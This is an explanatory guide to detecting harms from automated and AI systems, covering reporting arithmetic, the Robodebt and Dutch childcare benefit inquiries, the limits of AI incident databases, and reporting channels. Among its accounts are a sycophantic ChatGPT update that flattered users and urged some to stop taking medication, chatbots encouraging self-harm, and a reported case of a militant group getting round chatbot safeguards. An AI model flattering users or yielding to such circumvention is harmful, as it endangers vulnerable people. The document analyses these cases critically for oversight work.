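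A few dozen interviews are often enough to find where the delay arises. They should start with people who use the system, because complaint records include only the harms that someone reported. For each harm, the interviewer writes down when it happened, when the person first blamed the system, whom they told, and what the listener did next. If most people say "I didn't know who to ask", the delay clearly comes from not knowing where to report a harm. The interviewer should also ask the officials who could act on reports what they have received, and when.

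### How many reports to expect

Before anyone reads meaning into a count of reports, they should work out how many would arrive if the harm were real:

expected reports = users × risk per user × reporting rate

Take two countries where the same system harms 1 user in 10,000.

| | Larger country | Smaller country |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000,000 | 500,000 |
| People harmed | 500 | 50 |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 0.2% |
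| Expected reports | 25 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one report | Almost 100% | About 10% |

In the smaller country, each of the 50 people has a 99.8% chance of not filing a report, so the chance of no reports at all is about 90% (0.998^50). If these are yearly figures, the first report will take ten years on average. The system is equally dangerous in both countries, but the larger one can expect 250 times as many reports. A factor of 10 comes from the number of users, which an investigator can't change, and a factor of 25 comes from the reporting rate, which they perhaps can.

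The *rule of three* estimates how many people an investigator has to observe to find a rare harm. If each person has a probability *p* of suffering it, the chance that none of *n* people does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. An investigator therefore has to observe about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000.

"Observe" here means that someone would have known if harm had occurred. With a reporting rate of 0.2%, the smaller country's 500,000 users therefore provide only about as much information as 1,000 observed people. The rule also works in reverse: if 1,000 observed people show no harm, the true risk is probably below 3 in 1,000. An absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a risk near that limit could still mean about 1,500 victims among the 500,000 users.

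The smaller country would need a reporting rate of 6% to have a 95% chance of even one report. A single report isn't a pattern, and a 95% chance of three or more would require a reporting rate of about 13%. Both calculations assume that every user faces the same risk, independently of other users. They also assume that somebody knows the reporting rate, which is rarely the case.

However, a harm can be much easier to find when the risk is concentrated in one group. If all 50 victims belong to a language minority with 5,000 users, the risk in that group is 1 in 100, and observing 300 of its members is enough. Local knowledge about who is likely to be hurt can therefore make the necessary sample a hundred times smaller.

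### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Official inquiries have reconstructed two long delays in enough detail to date the steps. Both involved automated systems that governments used in decisions about benefits. Neither system was a chatbot, and the main calculation in one of them, Robodebt, was a division by 26. But the inquiries could demand internal memos, so their findings show what officials knew while the harm continued, and such evidence is rarely available from a private company.

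Robodebt was a scheme for finding people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's yearly pay from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). For example, a student might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year, lose the job, and then claim benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging would turn the pay into $1,000 every fortnight, so the student would seem to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Anyone who could not prove otherwise received a demand for money, in some cases for payments going back to 2010. Between 2016 and 2019 the scheme recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing*.

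The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how this could last so long. The table is based on its findings, as set out in the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law.

| Date | What happened | Who knew | What held things up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advise that averaging may not fit the law. Human Services finds that just over 95% of averaged debts differ from those worked out by hand. | Officials in each department | Nothing yet, as the scheme has not begun |
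| March 2015 | A Cabinet committee approves the scheme. The proposal does not mention averaging. | Some officials at Human Services | Acceptance: those deciding lack the main fact |
| May to November 2015 | In a pilot, about 60% of people don't respond. A draft brief on the results never goes to the department's secretary, its top official. | Compliance managers | Seeing the pattern |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warns her supervisor, a help desk and her directors that staff can't investigate debts properly. | Front-line staff and their managers | Acceptance |
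| December 2016 to January 2017 | Complaints and press criticism surge. An acting secretary asks for legal advice, and the returning secretary stops the work on it. | The public, ministers and both departments | Acceptance |
| January to April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looks into the scheme. Social Services withholds the 2014 advice, then sends it with a false explanation. | Officials, but not the Ombudsman | Acceptance |
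| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging is unlawful. Human Services neither appeals nor changes course. | The tribunal and, by May, the department's chief lawyer | Acceptance |
| August 2018 | Outside lawyers send Social Services a draft opinion on whether averaging is lawful. Nobody finalises it. | A few officials | Acceptance |
| September to November 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging breaks the law. The minister learns of this five weeks later and, in November, announces an end to debts raised by averaging alone. | The government | Nothing |

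The victims got through the early steps fairly quickly, because a demand for money is hard to overlook and carries a date and the sender's name. Public criticism was intense within 18 months of the scheme's start in July 2015, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. About two-thirds of the delay therefore came after the pattern was public, and better complaint forms would have done little to shorten that part.

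Officials handled cases one at a time, even where the pattern was on record. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases, going back to 2016, the tribunal was not satisfied that averaging had produced an accurate debt. It accepted averaging in another 114. Some people who received debt notices died by suicide. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the findings, these deaths may have led to reviews of the individual cases but did not lead either department to review the scheme.

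The Ombudsman's investigation was the best chance to end the scheme early. But the Ombudsman gave substantial weight to an assurance from Social Services that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report in their own defence. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues while preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The instructions given to the lawyers would have exposed the false explanation, so an outside investigator in a similar position should ask for all legal advice, including drafts and the instructions behind it.

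### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit. During an anti-fraud campaign, it stopped payments to whole groups of families and often reclaimed the full amount over a small mistake. Officials also labelled many parents deliberate fraudsters, which barred them from repaying in instalments. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, and the tax authority admitted scrutinising 11,000 people more closely because they had dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

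Software made fewer of the decisions in the Dutch case than in Australia. The authorities used risk profiles and shared data to choose whom to check, but NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) quotes a witness who objected that "they were not automated decisions", because a person had made them on purpose. The harm came from the selection combined with the harsh rules applied afterwards, so testing the risk profiles for accuracy would have found only part of the problem.

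Most of the dates below come from *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

| Date | What happened | Who knew | What held things up |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2010 | The National Ombudsman publishes several warnings about harsh fraud policy. | Cabinet and parliament | Acceptance |
| August 2013 to June 2014 | An official at the social affairs ministry warns that reclaiming the full sum severely punishes unwitting parents. Letters to the minister follow. | The ministry | Acceptance |
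| March 2017 | A specialist at the tax authority advises it, in the "Palmen memo", to compensate the parents in one large case. | People inside the tax authority | Acceptance |
| August 2017 | The Ombudsman publishes a report on that case, which involves several hundred families. Officials treat it as isolated and already solved. | Ministers, parliament and the public | Seeing the pattern |
| November 2019 | An advisory committee finds that the tax authority was institutionally biased in the same case. | As above | Seeing the pattern |
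| March 2020 | The committee and government auditors find that the problems went well beyond it. | As above | Nothing |

More than six years passed between the official's warning and the finding that the problem was widespread. Slow acceptance was part of the reason here too. In 2017 the Ombudsman personally told Eric Wiebes, the minister responsible for the tax authority, about the problems. A month later Wiebes told parliament that nothing pointed to unnecessary harm, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. But unlike in Australia, much of the delay came from assuming that the known victims were the only ones. The cases of a few hundred families were public from August 2017, and it took until March 2020 to establish that many others had suffered in the same way. Someone could have checked this much earlier by drawing a random sample of parents from other fraud cases.

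This was partly because information was passed on poorly. According to a report by two lawyers, described in DutchNews.nl (2021), details of people's problems often stayed with the staff who answered the tax office's phones, whose superiors told them that "this is the law and that is all there is to it". The Palmen memo did not reach parliament until November 2020 (*Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'*, 2021). A member of the inquiry told parliament that the inquiry did not have the memo at first.

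These two timelines probably exaggerate how often acceptance is the main obstacle. Governments hold inquiries into harms that eventually came to light. If a case stops at an earlier step because the victims never learn that software was involved, there is no inquiry to produce a timeline. In addition, the Dutch inquiry's remit covered ministers and top officials but not junior staff. Both countries are also rich and have ombudsmen, courts and an active press. Where these are missing, more cases presumably go unrecorded.

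### Harms that leave no event to report

A teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot is one of the standing conditions that Gomez and colleagues describe. Unlike a debt notice, it has no date, so a parent has nothing to enter on a form with fields for what happened and when. Raising the reporting rate doesn't help much if there is no event to report.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents in which someone under 18 suffered harm or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers independently assigned each incident one harm to the individual child, one wider harm to society and one main cause, then settled their disagreements. Sexualised images and sexual exploitation made up 447 incidents, a third of the total, and addiction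 or compulsive use made up 79. The researchers also had a code for desensitisation, in which a child gradually stops reacting to disturbing material, but did not assign it to any incident.

One of Jiao and colleagues' worked examples shows how a slow harm can go uncounted. A 14-year-old boy talked to a companion chatbot for months, became attached to it, and died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues code incidents by the reported outcome, so the individual harm is loss of life, and his earlier dependence on the chatbot appears only in the entry for the cause. The case became public because he died. A child who is equally dependent but still alive would probably not be in any of the three archives. A filter that checks one message at a time might also miss such a case, because each message can be acceptable even when months of them do damage.

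The 79 incidents of compulsive use show that gradual harms sometimes become public. Lawsuits and regulators' announcements may have brought some of them to light, because both attach a specific date to a gradual harm. Jiao and colleagues did not record how each incident became public, but they suggest that future work should.

The study by Jiao and colleagues can't measure how many children are dependent on chatbots. They argue convincingly, from how reports arise, that archives undercount slow harms, but the archives contain no figure to check this against. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reaches the same conclusion about over-reliance in education and the effects of AI companions on relationships, but this adds only limited support because she worked from one of the same archives. Jiao and colleagues also used mostly English sources and did not code incidents by country,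 and none of the incidents includes a child's own account. The coders' agreement on types of harm (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect) is good enough only for tentative conclusions, and their agreement on causes was lower, at 0.67. Finding out how common emotional reliance is will require asking users or studying their conversations.

### Reasons not to look, and the danger of false alarms

People who look for harm can be worse off if they find it. The Australian government had budgeted for Robodebt to save $4.77 billion. It saved about $406 million and cost $971 million, according to the Attorney-General's Department, so an honest early review would have saved taxpayers money. But it would have hurt the officials involved, who had promised the savings and worked in a department where people feared delivering bad news. In 2017, the consultants PwC had almost finished a critical report when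 the department's secretary decided it should not be delivered. In the Netherlands, money reclaimed from parents helped to justify the cost of enforcement. That gave agencies a reason to look for fraud "even where none existed", according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024).

Companies have similar reasons not to study harm. A study costs money, produces documents that a claimant's lawyer can demand, and can make a company look worse than a competitor that never checked. OpenAI could estimate the share of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania only because it looked for those signs. If critics treat such an estimate as an admission of wrongdoing, other companies will learn not to make one. Requiring every company to measure the same thing would remove most of the disadvantage of measuring.

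Raising the alarm too early also does damage. If a regulator withdraws a health chatbot after two frightening stories, people who live hours from a clinic may lose the only advice they had. Both benefits affairs grew partly out of exaggerated fears about fraud. The Royal Commission heard that welfare fraud in Australia was minuscule, although ministers had given a different impression for years. The Dutch House of Representatives later admitted that MPs and journalists had pushed for tougher policy based on one-dimensional stories. Innocent parents suffered as a result.

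Critics can also make a harmful system easier to defend by relying on weak evidence. In early 2017, Human Services disclosed that about 80% of its initial letters had ended in a debt, and critics described the other 20% as a "20 per cent error rate". The department could dispute this, because a letter that led to no debt was not necessarily a mistake. Whether the debts themselves were right mattered more, and the department's own 2014 analysis, which the critics did not have, suggested that nearly all averaged debts were at least somewhat wrong. The critics would have had a stronger case if they had demanded that a few hundred randomly chosen debts be recalculated by hand.

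Ending a scheme permanently requires much stronger evidence than asking for records or pausing part of it. Human Services suspended some of its averaging from February to August 2017 while it repaired the process, so it could have paused the rest while it took legal advice. Parliament had just abolished the six-year limit on recovering such debts, so the government could still have collected the money later if the critics were wrong.

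## Using public incident databases and reading their counts

Someone who suspects a new harm but has no power to demand internal memos will usually begin by searching a public incident database, such as the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor or AIAAIC. These are free and together hold thousands of cases. A single record can show that a harm has probably happened to somebody. People also use the number of records to argue that a harm is common, rare or growing, but the databases are much less reliable for that.

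### How a news story becomes a record

Suppose a newspaper in Mombasa reports that a fake video of a well-known doctor has persuaded people to buy useless diabetes pills. The story enters the AI Incident Database only if someone submits it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions when the paper was written, and that just 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, although some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search in other languages.

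An editor then decides whether the story meets the database's rules, and whether it describes a new incident or belongs with one already on file. Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded the archive in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. The editors don't check every claim themselves, as Atherton and McGregor point out, so a record means only that a source has alleged something. AIAAIC similarly takes submissions from the public, which its editors review.

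The OECD's monitor finds incidents in news coverage, so nobody has to submit them. According to the OECD, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A language model then labels each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. The software processes the news in four-day windows, so a follow-up article a week later can become a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor and 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database; duplication accounts for some of the difference in incidents.

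| Step | AI Incident Database and AIAAIC | OECD monitor | What drops out or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes the story | Usually a journalist, sometimes a court or a researcher | A news outlet | Slow harms, and victims who never meet a reporter |
| The story reaches the database | A contributor submits it | The news service collects it | Stories in outlets and languages that nobody follows |
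| Screening | An editor applies the rules | A language model sorts it | Borderline cases, and stories that the model misreads |
| Grouping | An editor attaches it to an incident | Software groups articles by event and date | The number of victims, or the number of events |
| Description | An editor summarises the reports | A language model fills in the categories | Anything the reporter left out, often including which AI system it was |

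The way a database groups harms can shrink or inflate its incident count. The AI Incident Database records the Dutch childcare benefits affair as a single incident, despite the number of families it ruined. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that nobody can say exactly when the algorithm began to influence decisions or when the harm to the families ended, and that the alternative to one record is a separate record for every family.

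The OECD's monitor tends to overcount. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The same search in the AI Incident Database produced 2 records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated how many harmful events those records described, and its total rose from 2 for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two records that summarised general findings. One of them was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

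### Why so few records come from Africa

*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that African countries accounted for an average of about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. If incidents were recorded in proportion to population, Africa's share would be about 14 times as large in the OECD's monitor and more than four times as large in the AI Incident Database.

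Africans probably use AI less than the world average, but lower use can't explain a gap this large. It would account for the OECD figure only if about 1.3% of working-age Africans used AI, compared with 17.8% of working-age people worldwide. South Africa's users alone would make up most of that 1.3%, because the country has roughly 4% of the continent's people and a 23.1% usage rate.

Part of the difference between the two databases probably arises because the AI Incident Database scans African news sources and fact-checking services, whereas the OECD relies on international news outlets. This is encouraging because adding local sources is inexpensive.

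Most of the African records in the databases concern deepfakes, scams and fraud. Iradukunda says this is because such harms are easier to discover. A fake video is public, and fact-checkers are paid to look for it. If a ministry's software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the only evidence may be a letter to that person. False information may therefore dominate the records because fact-checkers look for it, not because it is Africa's main AI problem.

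### What can make a count rise

The formula for expected reports also applies to database records, so a count can rise when any one of the formula's three factors rises. The table gives four different reasons why the records for a hypothetical system could rise from 20 in its first year to 40 in its second.

| What changed | Users | People harmed per million users | Share of cases that become records | Records |
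|---|---|---|---|---|
| (First year) | 10 million | 20 | 10% | 20 |
| More people use it | 20 million | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| It becomes more dangerous | 10 million | 40 | 10% | 40 |
| Journalists take more interest | 10 million | 20 | 20% | 40 |
| A safer version spreads widely | 40 million | 10 | 10% | 40 |

Only the third row is a reason to withdraw a new version. In the fourth row, nothing has happened to the users. In the last row, twice as many people are harmed, even though each user is half as likely to be.

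*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that records in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that by October 2025 the year's total had passed that of 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the growth partly reflects closer media attention. AI use also grew very fast in those years, so the counts don't show whether AI systems became more or less dangerous per use.

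Shares can also mislead, because each theme's share depends on how much coverage the others get. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD study, sorts the monitor's records into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. But the share of privacy cases can fall while their number rises if coverage of deepfakes grows faster. Comparisons over time also have to allow for changes in method, such as the one the OECD made to its monitor in November 2024.

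### Self-driving cars: checking the records against mandatory reports

To check how well news-based records track a harm, researchers need a separate count of it. Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and must also report how many miles their cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database.

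Abraham and colleagues wanted to know whether the database could at least show what stage a harm has reached, and they propose six phases for AI harms. Similarly, health officials often have to declare the phase of an epidemic without knowing the true number of cases.

| Phase | What is happening |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody has looked |
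| Rare occurrence | Incidents appear now and then, at a low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and no control works yet |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are few and mild, though the risk remains |

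A harm in the first two phases may only need monitoring, while one in the next two justifies an immediate investigation. A harm can also return to an earlier phase if a control stops working.

The correlation between the two series' monthly counts was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. Reporting delay was not the main reason. News reports in this part of the database appeared 170 days after the incident on average, but a few very late articles raise that average, and the fitted curve implies a median of about 17 days. Even when Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the best correlation was only 0.199, which could easily be chance.

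The phases rarely matched either. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.062.

Counts in the AI Incident Database can mislead readers about whether risk is rising. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise suspended its service. Its collisions in the state's reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but self-driving incidents in the database rose slightly because journalists were writing so much about the subject.

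The overall comparison is a little unfair to the database because its 75 incidents include Teslas with a person at the wheel and events outside California, neither of which belongs in the state's figures. The database also never recorded more than four incidents in a month, so much of the variation is chance. Even a random sample of collisions that small would match the full series only moderately. (The paper also counts 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, but there are 74, so either the dates or the count must be wrong.) None of these problems explains the Cruise episode.

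With mileage data, incidents can be counted per mile driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell slightly over the period, which Abraham and colleagues take as a sign that the incidents were due to growing deployment rather than growing danger. But the fall could easily have happened by chance (p = 0.274), so these data can't show whether the cars became safer.

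Mengesha and colleagues have better evidence on that question, from crash reports that the federal government requires. Reported self-driving crashes almost doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven more than tripled, from 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is partly an extrapolation, but it would have to be far too high to reverse the result.

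Abraham and colleagues conclude that no formula applied to the database can determine a harm's phase, and that a panel of experts should do it using both the records and their knowledge of the industry. Their data support the first conclusion, since a single month with four incidents led the formula to place self-driving cars in "rapid expansion" at the end of the series.

The evidence for expert panels is thinner. As a demonstration, the researchers read the records and picked out three turning points in California: the first incident involving Waymo (another driverless taxi company) in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022, and its departure in 2023. These choices are sensible, but the researchers had already seen the state's figures, so a proper test would use experts who hadn't seen them.

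### Deepfakes: a result that depends on the model

Nobody has to report deepfakes, and the number of people making them is unknown, so Abraham and colleagues had to use substitutes for these figures when they analysed 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025. For exposure, they used the popularity of eight free deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users give stars to projects they like. They halved each star's weight every 24 months to allow for programs going out of date. For media attention, they used Google searches for "deepfake". They then estimated how many incidents to expect each month and looked for lasting changes in the difference between the expected and actual numbers.

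They found such a change in March 2022. The database recorded about 0.2 or 0.3 incidents a month before it and an average of 6.5 afterwards. The raw count didn't surge until 2023, so the adjusted figures seem to give a year's warning. But even if the date is right, the warning came only in hindsight, because the method used three more years of data to find the change.

The date also changes with the model's settings. If the model is allowed more breaks, the lasting rise begins in January 2023, about when the raw count began to rise sharply, so the model gives no early warning. The break falls in February 2022 when stars lose their weight faster, and in September 2021 in another run with the original 24 months. In every version, recorded incidents are rare in the early years and common later, which the raw count also shows.

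Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. Both came out in 2023, more than a year later, so something else must explain the break, if there was one. The programs could have contributed to the later surge.

The substitute for exposure, here the number of stars on GitHub programs, matters even more than the date. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the whole period. The programs had gained so many stars by then that the adjusted risk was close to its long-term average, and one version of the analysis labelled these months "rare, mitigated". Another version labelled the whole period since March 2022 "endemic, mitigated". Abraham and colleagues prefer "endemic, unmitigated", because nobody has shown that any measure reduced the harm. A regulator could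 therefore draw three different conclusions from the same records. Stars measure programmers' interest, so they can miss people who make fake images with Grok without visiting GitHub.

The finding that a TikTok policy from August 2020 sharply reduced the risk deserves even less weight. It compares the three months before the policy with the three months after, and the database was then recording about one deepfake every three or four months.

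Such verdicts spread quickly. Early in 2026, the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model" in an informal round-up of recent incidents. As Abraham and colleagues recount, *The Guardian* ran an article four days later under a headline about a study that had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

### Turning a count into an answerable question

Mengesha and colleagues start with a question rather than the records. Their monitoring questions have four parts: a *subject* (who or what is at risk), an *opportunity* (what exposes them to the harm), a *risk event* (the harm to be counted) and a *timeframe*. This turns "Are chatbots driving people to suicide?" into a question an analyst can try to answer: "When American users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many conversations did the chatbot encourage these or fail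 to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025?"

The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in each period, using the best evidence available. The first tier of evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as crash reports. The second is a combination of several partial sources, and the third is a plausible range from experts. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree, the analyst moves to the fourth tier and gives no estimate. The analyst gives the final answer the same confidence level as its least certain part.

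The two trends together place the harm on one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rises | Exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rises** | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |
| **Harm per exposure falls** | Mitigating: keep watching | Receding: continue what works |

If the evidence can't show the direction of one of the trends, the harm is *unclassifiable*.

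No direct count exists for the question about chatbots and self-harm. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of Americans using any chatbot in a given week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had such a conversation each week, which gives roughly 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

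OpenAI had also published how often its models gave undesired answers in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. From those results, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the share of undesired answers was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as newer models replaced older ones. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

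The total therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7, while exposure tripled. Harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its former level (1.7 divided by 3), so the trajectory is "mitigating", even though more people had a harmful conversation than the year before.

To allow for error, they treated each harm estimate as probably right to within a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate to within a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values from those ranges many times and classified each draw, which gave 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. These aren't quite ordinary probabilities, because the method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt. Without that adjustment, the same inputs give a little over 80% for mitigating. For self-driving cars, where the crashes are counted directly, the method gives 91% even with the adjustment.

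The percentages allow for errors in the estimates but not in the assumptions behind them, most of which extend one company's figures to everyone else. Mengesha and colleagues assume that the 0.15% held throughout two years, that people who use other chatbots resemble ChatGPT's users, and that other companies' models answered as well as OpenAI's. They calculated the harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad answers, so the estimated number of conversations largely cancels out of the harm per conversation. The result then depends mainly on the fall in the share of bad answers, from 60% in 2024 to an average of about 33% in 2025. Both figures come from OpenAI's tests, so the finding that chatbots became safer per conversation depends on assuming that the whole industry improved as much as OpenAI reported for its own models.

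The totals are probably too high as well, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests, and a model that fails 60% of those presumably fails less often in ordinary ones. This is a bigger problem for quoting "4 million harmful conversations" as a fact than for reading the trend.

An average can also hide the people most at risk. Most of the publicised suicides involve teenagers, and many teenagers use companion apps, which let users talk to an invented character. Character.AI, the largest, had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. These apps tend to agree with users instead of challenging them, so their answers may not have improved along with ChatGPT's. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers or companion apps separately, which would be more useful to a school or a parent than the overall average.

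Yearly totals also hide changes within the year. On the same assumptions, harmful conversations peaked at around 650,000 a month in July 2025 and fell to about 130,000 by December, roughly the level of January 2024, even though the total for 2025 was higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period. Using shorter periods would help wherever the data allow it.

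Three of the five worked examples could not be classified: AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, and investment scams that use deepfakes. Criminals don't announce their failed attempts, so nobody knows how many people they targeted. More questions will be unclassifiable in countries with fewer surveys and official statistics. But the exercise takes only an hour or two per question, and it identifies which missing figure a regulator should ask for.

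A larger limitation is that an analyst has to name the harm before writing the question. Mengesha and colleagues write that applying the method "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms." Their question about self-harm, for example, could be asked only after someone had noticed that chatbots were having conversations about it. The method can show whether a known harm is getting worse, but finding new harms requires other methods.

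### What the databases are still good for

An investigator who reads the records instead of counting them may learn from one detailed case in another country how a harm comes about, which system was involved and how the case came to light. Such a case can also show that a harm that looks new has happened before.

Reports that don't qualify as incidents are often the most useful for early detection. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of reports that the AI Incident Database had not accepted as incidents because they concerned risks that had not yet caused harm. The database now files these as issues, and some will be the first public description of a harm that occurs later.

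An incident recorded in one place can also serve as a warning elsewhere. Iradukunda cites a July 2026 report that Boko Haram, an armed group in West and Central Africa, got around the safeguards of six chatbots and used them to plan attacks and design weapons. The same models are on sale almost everywhere, so other groups could presumably use the same methods.

The archive also contains evidence of how companies respond to complaints. Richards and colleagues found a response on file for only 48 incidents, about 5% of the total, and many incidents involving large, easily identified technology companies had none. When companies did respond, they tended to give harmed organisations more substantial answers than they gave individual users, although this is based on few cases. Members of an affected community could use such records to decide whether to complain individually or through an organisation.

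Counts have a modest use as a minimum. If a database has well-documented cases of ten different people suffering a harm, the true number is at least ten. To get this minimum, someone has to remove duplicates and general articles by hand, and sort the cases by when the harm happened, not when the article appeared. They also have to check what each field means. For example, none of the 75 self-driving incidents has the highest severity rating, although some were fatal crashes. Abraham and colleagues think this is because the field measures wider social or regulatory impact, not physical injury.

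Someone investigating the fake doctor in Mombasa should therefore search at least two of the databases, in English and Swahili, for other invented doctors and useless pills. A match from Brazil or India might reveal how the fraudsters take payment, and so which bank or phone company could stop them. If the search finds nothing, the investigator has learned very little about how many people in Kenya bought the pills. Submitting the case takes a few minutes and lets later investigators find it.

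## Collecting reports from the people affected

Public databases of AI harms mostly contain cases that journalists have already covered. A reporting channel, such as a phone line or a form inside an app, lets affected people describe what happened to them, so it can pick up cases that never make the news. But a channel can collect thousands of complaints without anyone noticing a pattern.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for avoiding this. People report their experiences with a particular AI system to a channel, the channel's operator pools the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and certain results lead to action. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public channel for AI in mainstream use that has all three parts, so the evidence comes from channels that have only some of them and from other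 fields.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained on social media that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, a fault known as *sycophancy*. Some answers were dangerous, such as those encouraging people to stop taking their medication. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

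The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, and none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Users' ratings had probably made the problem worse, because OpenAI had started training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. People can like an answer that harms them, so a rating button is a poor substitute for a harm report.

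Dai and colleagues suggest that X (formerly Twitter) worked as a crude way of pooling reports, since likes and reposts pushed similar complaints to the top. Complaints about sycophancy spread easily this way because it affected almost everyone and produced funny screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Their accounts reached national magazines, but Dai and colleagues found no OpenAI post that addressed them.

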